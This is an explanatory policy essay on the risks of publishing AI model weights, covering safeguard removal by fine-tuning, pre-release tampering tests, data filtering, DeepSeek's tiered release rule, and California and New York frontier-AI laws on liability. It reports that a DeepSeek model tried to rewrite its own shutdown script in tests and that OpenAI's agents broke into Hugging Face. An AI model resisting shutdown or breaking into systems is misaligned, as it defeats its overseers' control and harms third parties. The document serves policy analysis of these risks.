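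Hostile users can remove the safeguards from published weights. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while fine-tuning for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change.

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous deliberate tampering could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described training gpt-oss further to make it as capable as they could in biology and in cyberattacks. The resulting model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models but did not substantially advance what was already available.

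This is close to an experimental version of the fourth step. OpenAI did it before release, which partly answers NTIA's worry about evidence arriving too late. However, OpenAI chose the tests and assessed the results itself, and the reassuring result applies only to one model in the summer of 2025. The method would be just as useful if it gave an alarming result, but the developer would then have to decide whether to release the model anyway.

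Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text on hazardous biology. The filtered models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web.

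The results are encouraging for biology, where the worrying texts form a fairly distinct group. Filtering seems less likely to help with cyberattacks, because repairing code requires knowledge of how it fails. The results also come from a 6.9-billion-parameter model, so they don't show that the protection would hold in one a hundred times larger, which might infer some of the missing knowledge.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not a new kind of attack, and the agency said good security practice would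 have stopped nearly all of them.

This evidence makes the 2024 statement that nobody knew of attackers succeeding with open models out of date, at least for cyberattacks in general, but it does not show how large the marginal risk is. Some of these attackers bought stolen access to models, so they might have managed without open ones, though they would have paid more and risked losing the account. The extra risk from open weights in cybersecurity now looks real but moderate, and it falls mainly on organisations that neglect basic precautions.

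### Attackers and defenders

In software, the signatories of the July 2026 letter have a good case that open models help defenders. NTIA cited threat-detection tools that defenders built by fine-tuning open models. A company can run these models without giving sensitive data to an outsider. Defenders can also use open models to imitate a likely attacker, and once they find a flaw, they can send a fix to every user.

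But the repair helps only those who install it, and many hospitals and small firms run old systems that they rarely update. An attacker can start using a new model the day it is released. NTIA also observed that many developers do their most effective security work internally, so some of the defensive benefit does not depend on publishing anything. A developer could give defenders early access to a closed model, or delay publishing the weights until defenders have had time to make repairs. Openness probably helps defenders of software in the long run, but the weeks after a powerful model is released may be dangerous.

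Defence is harder in biology than in software. Instead of repairing code, defenders must develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or drug, which takes months or years while the disease spreads, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. This is the main reason to doubt that wide access favours defenders in every field, and Anthropic's chief executive shares that doubt.

The usual answer is that information was never the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, which also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can control some of these. In July 2024 NTIA found that no model, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than the internet did, and Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies with similar results. However, those findings concern models that are now more than two years old. Özcan and colleagues report that by January 2025 the *International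 AI Safety Report*, written with experts from 30 countries, recorded broad agreement that future models would very probably give significant help to motivated people of average expertise. Controls on materials remain worthwhile and justify accepting some risk from models, but that risk still needs to be measured.

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot release only its defensive abilities. A model good enough to protect a bank's software may also be good at biology, and everyone who downloads it gets both abilities. Filtering might one day separate them, but until it does, helping cyber defenders more than attackers cannot justify publishing a model that also gives real help to someone making a pathogen.

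### The rising baseline

Comparing each model only to those already available can miss risk that accumulates across releases, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose each of ten successive models makes a certain attack 5% more likely to succeed than the last one did. A regulator who considered only each model's marginal risk would approve all ten because each increase is small, even though together they make the attack 63% more likely to succeed (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

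The baseline also depends on the least careful developer. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers releasing capable open-weight systems. If one of them releases a model it should have withheld, the others can say that releasing similar models adds no risk.

Holding back a second model does not remove the first from anyone's computer, which is why NTIA included its third condition. But the second model can still do harm if it is cheaper to run or easier to adapt, and NTIA explicitly said that the existence of equally unsafe models does not by itself make it wise to release another. The sensible remedy is to keep the marginal comparison and add a fixed limit on how dangerous a published model may be, whatever earlier models can do.

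### DeepSeek's release rule

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page policy that combines these two ideas. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company compares each new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading closed ones. It does so separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that is mediocre overall can therefore land in the top tier for biology. The comparison yields three tiers:

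| Tier | Result of the comparison in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against the company's "red lines", strict safeguards and approval by an internal committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | The red-line analysis must also show a documented safety margin |

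L1 applies NTIA's third condition by giving an easier route to a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. The red lines provide the fixed limit, since they mark a level of danger that does not depend on other companies' releases. 程 (2026) reported in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that assessors must record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of a release to each risk. Recording the cumulative contribution addresses the problem of small steps, provided somebody acts on it, but it is unclear who would at L1, where the red-line analysis is not required.

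DeepSeek approves a model's online service and the publication of its weights separately, so it may sell access to a model whose weights it does not publish. Before publishing any weights, it must also test the model without the filters that protect the online service, because people who download the weights do not get those filters. In an assessment that DeepSeek commissioned, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). At L2, the company must also consider releasing the model in stages and give priority to safeguards that still work after the weights are published.

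The weak point is that DeepSeek judges itself. The committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites outside experts only when it thinks they are needed. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questioned whether companies would keep such promises when safety conflicted with profit. ChinaTechNews adds that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for top-tier models. Outsiders will get a summary of the test results and the reasons for each release, but may be unable to check how close a model came to a red line.

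DeepSeek's record gives some reason for caution. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that the company had safety-tested its v3.2 model before releasing it a year earlier, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, Mistral and the American company xAI. The policy is a considerable improvement. It is also evidence against the claim that nobody can apply a capability test to open-weight models, since a leading developer of such models has now written one for itself. A regulator could adopt the same tiers and have someone other than the developer decide which tier a model belongs in.

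## Which duties open, academic and small developers can meet

A company can test a model before publishing its weights just as it would before selling access. Duties that continue after release, such as switching the model off or answering for other people's modified versions, are harder to meet. California legislators debated these duties at length in 2024 when they considered a bill called SB 1047.

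### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Yann LeCun of Meta opposed it. The three researchers shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks.

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Someone who fine-tuned such a model also counted as a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation, so the agency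 could not have extended the bill to models that were cheap to train.

Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and publish a safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing such a harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. Later, it had to get a yearly outside audit and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

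If a violation hurt someone or created an imminent danger, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just above the threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million, in addition to any damages.

### The objections and the amendments

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in August 2024 that a "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on a model that somebody might turn off. Others pointed out that developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener answered that the duty applied only to what the developer controlled, and he amended the bill to say so. The final definition of a full shutdown covers training, and any model or derivative "controlled by a developer". In late September, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s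 AI safety bill* (2024) still listed the kill switch among the provisions that opponents described wrongly. The amendment made the duty feasible for open developers, but it also meant that the duty would not cover a dangerous copy that someone else controlled.

Open developers also objected that they could not foresee every fine-tune. LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill* explained that they often do not know what others do with a downloaded model. Supporters replied that the bill required sensible precautions and did not make developers guarantee the result. Amendments in August replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. Bustamante reported for the European Audiovisual Observatory that the amendments also removed a planned Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury.

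The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning came from the same round of amendments. A start-up that spent less than that adapting a large model would not become a developer under the law, but the original developer would still be responsible for guarding against such adaptations.

Read literally, the bill's definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would leave out nearly every version made by outsiders. However, the developer also had to test for risks from later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, whatever they cost. A court would therefore probably have considered cheap fine-tunes when judging how careful the developer had been.

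The most persistent objection was that companies would stop publishing models on which universities and start-ups depend. Mozilla told Roll Call that the bill would probably have shut out people building on open source, including academics and non-profit groups. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of several AI companies, thought legislators should regulate harmful applications rather than the underlying technology. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), he credited Li with reaching politicians, Garry Tan with organising the start-up investor Y Combinator against the bill, and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, with organising much of the wider campaign.

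These critics often treated two kinds of burden as one. The direct burden on small developers was close to zero. Universities do not spend $100 million to train a model, and the hobbyist's fine-tune in the earlier calculation used about six million times less compute than the bill's fine-tuning threshold. The bill also required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, but such a cluster would contain tens of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips.

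The more serious objection is that developers could indirectly lose access to open models. A company earns little directly from a model it gives away, so it may keep the weights private to avoid even a modest legal risk. The sponsors could answer that the bill would not have covered even Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with less than half the threshold compute. The bill also reserved a seat for the open-source community on the board that would approve new thresholds, and included plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to help academics and start-ups. But none of this guaranteed that Meta would release its next, larger model.

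Later events weaken the objection but don't disprove it. Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark 1.1 private in 2026, although California had never enacted SB 1047's duties. Universities can therefore lose access to such weights for purely commercial reasons, and exempting open developers will not necessarily prevent that. Liability might still have made companies close their models sooner.

### Newsom's veto

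Both houses passed the bill by large majorities in August 2024. On 17 September, according to the law firm Covington & Burling, Governor Gavin Newsom said he was worried about its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He vetoed the bill on 29 September but did not mention open source in his official message.

Newsom (2024) objected instead that the bill selected models by their cost and compute. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

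The two explanations would lead to different laws. A legislator worried about open source would keep the size thresholds and soften the duties on derivatives, while one who followed the veto message might regulate smaller models too, including those of some universities and start-ups that SB 1047 spared. The remark on 17 September suggests that the open-source campaign had reached Newsom, but does not show that the campaign was why he vetoed the bill. Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress had also opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*.

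### What California and New York passed instead

Newsom asked a group of experts co-led by Li for advice. The group, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, after Bengio and others had reviewed a draft. It took no position on any particular bill. It proposed "trust but verify", under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check what they disclose.

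Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, based on the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. A California Assembly committee had first set the revenue threshold at $100 million to protect start-ups. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators addressed opponents' concerns by raising it to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

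New York's law, the RAISE Act, has a similar history. Its first version included a minimum training cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, but the Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois has also passed a frontier law.

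| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main thresholds | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train | 10^26 FLOP; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Exemption for universities | None | None | Academic research at accredited New York colleges |
| Shutdown | Models and derivatives the developer controls | None | None |
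| Ban on releasing a model | If it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

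The academic exemption in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also covers Empire AI, a computing consortium that serves the state's universities. The exemption has little effect today because no university trains models with 10^26 FLOP. If a large research university did, it would need the exemption, because its annual revenue would be far above the act's $500 million threshold. The exemption applies only "to the extent" that a college is doing academic research, so it would not cover a commercial product. Unlike the EU's research exclusion, it has no clause that ends it when a researcher publishes the weights.

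The revenue test may also exempt some well-funded companies from SB 53's stricter duties. Reflection AI, for example, could use investors' money to train a frontier model while its revenue stayed below $500 million. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. It would not have to publish a safety framework or its risk assessments, or face the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers.

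A large open-weight developer such as Meta gets no exemption for its licence. Both laws define deploying a model to include letting others copy or modify it, so a company that publishes the weights of a frontier model must meet the same duties as one that sells access:

- It must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and review those assessments before deciding to release a model.
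- It must publish summaries of the assessments with each new frontier model and disclose how far outside evaluators took part.
- It must send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models.
- It must report critical safety incidents.

An open developer can meet all of these duties. Even the cybersecurity provision covers only "unreleased" weights, so publishing them does not breach it. SB 53's deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so the developer need not monitor every copy. New York's deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to believe that one has.

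The successors to SB 1047 are easier to comply with partly because they require less. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 1047 might have required a report, because its list of incidents included a model acting on its own in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it that August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Requiring prompt reports of such events would not burden open developers in particular, since the hack happened during OpenAI's own testing.

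California may also change who is covered. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, after hearing from academics, the open-source community and others. Singer and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that early decisions, including which companies to cover, will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

### Who answers for a stranger's fine-tune

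Suppose a large company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights. A stranger using a false name spends $300 fine-tuning a copy to write malware and stop refusing requests, then posts the modified model online. Criminals use it to attack a power network, causing $600 million in damage but no injuries.

Under SB 1047 this would have been a critical harm, and California's attorney general could have sued the company if it had not taken reasonable care before release. The damage is below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, so the company might not have to report the attack. The state could still penalise the company for failing to follow its own framework. The stranger would have no duties as a developer under any of the three texts, and would not become a provider under the EU's one-third rule. Criminal and negligence law would still apply to everyone involved.

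One option is to make the original company pay for the damage however careful it was. It has the money, it created the capability, and it chose to publish. Victims would get compensation, and the company would have to count possible harm to others as a cost of release. But it would also pay for crimes it could not prevent, or stop once the copies had spread. Few companies would publish a powerful model on those terms, and universities would lose access to models that had never caused harm.

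If only the modifier is responsible, the company has no financial reason to check how easily someone could turn its model into a weapon. The modifier deserves most of the blame, but the victims may never find this person, who could not pay $600 million anyway. Industry groups had been more worried about developers being held responsible. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* objected that an earlier version of RAISE made developers liable for what third parties did with their models. The final version lets a large developer argue that someone else is responsible for the harm, and gives victims no new right to sue.

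Slater (2026, *Supporting Openness & Safety*) proposes that each person's duties should depend on what they actually know and control. He does not want to exempt open developers from regulation, but he opposes making them monitor everything others do with their work. His example is a California law that requires operating systems to collect users' ages. Volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may have no user accounts, and so no way to ask, so legislators exempted systems whose licences let people copy, redistribute and modify them. Exempting systems by licence made sense in this case because the duty depended on a control the volunteers did not have.

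A company can test a frontier model before release, while it still has full control of the weights. In the example, the company could have tested a deliberately tampered copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and could then have withheld the weights. After publication, it should have only the duties it can still carry out, such as warning the public and removing dangerous versions from sites it runs. The stranger controlled the fine-tuning and knew its purpose, so they should be responsible for the harmful version. A platform that hosts that version should take it down once it learns what the model does.

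The same rule protects hobbyists better than a rule based on compute alone. A hobbyist who accidentally weakens a model's safeguards while training it to write poetry may use as much compute as the stranger did, but has no harmful purpose and may not know the safeguards are weaker.

Slater's proposal should be corrected so that the law treats a developer as knowing what a competent test would have shown. If only actual knowledge counts, a company can avoid responsibility by not running tests. If a competent test would have shown that a cheap fine-tune made the model far better at cyberattacks than anything already available, the company was careless to publish and should share the liability. If the tampered model would have added almost nothing to what was already available, responsibility should rest with the stranger and the criminals.

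SB 1047 did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and "elsewhere" could include a smaller AI model outside the bill's thresholds. SB 53 excludes such information only if it is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model". Under SB 53, a developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer because an older open model gives the same one, which limits the problem of a rising baseline.

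The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes giving leading AI companies a safe harbour from antitrust law so they could cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would help the universities and start-ups that feared losing access under SB 1047, and the evaluation might have caught the malware problem before release. But the safe harbour covers antitrust claims, so it would not settle who pays for the attack on the power network.

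Legislators could add a separate safe harbour for liability. A developer would be presumed to have taken reasonable care if it passed an independent test of the tampered model and published an honest summary of the results. SB 1047 came close by directing courts to consider the quality of a developer's testing and safety protocol, but neither was conclusive. A presumption would give open developers more certainty, but could protect a company whose evaluator missed something serious. It should therefore end if the company learns of a serious danger and keeps distributing the model.
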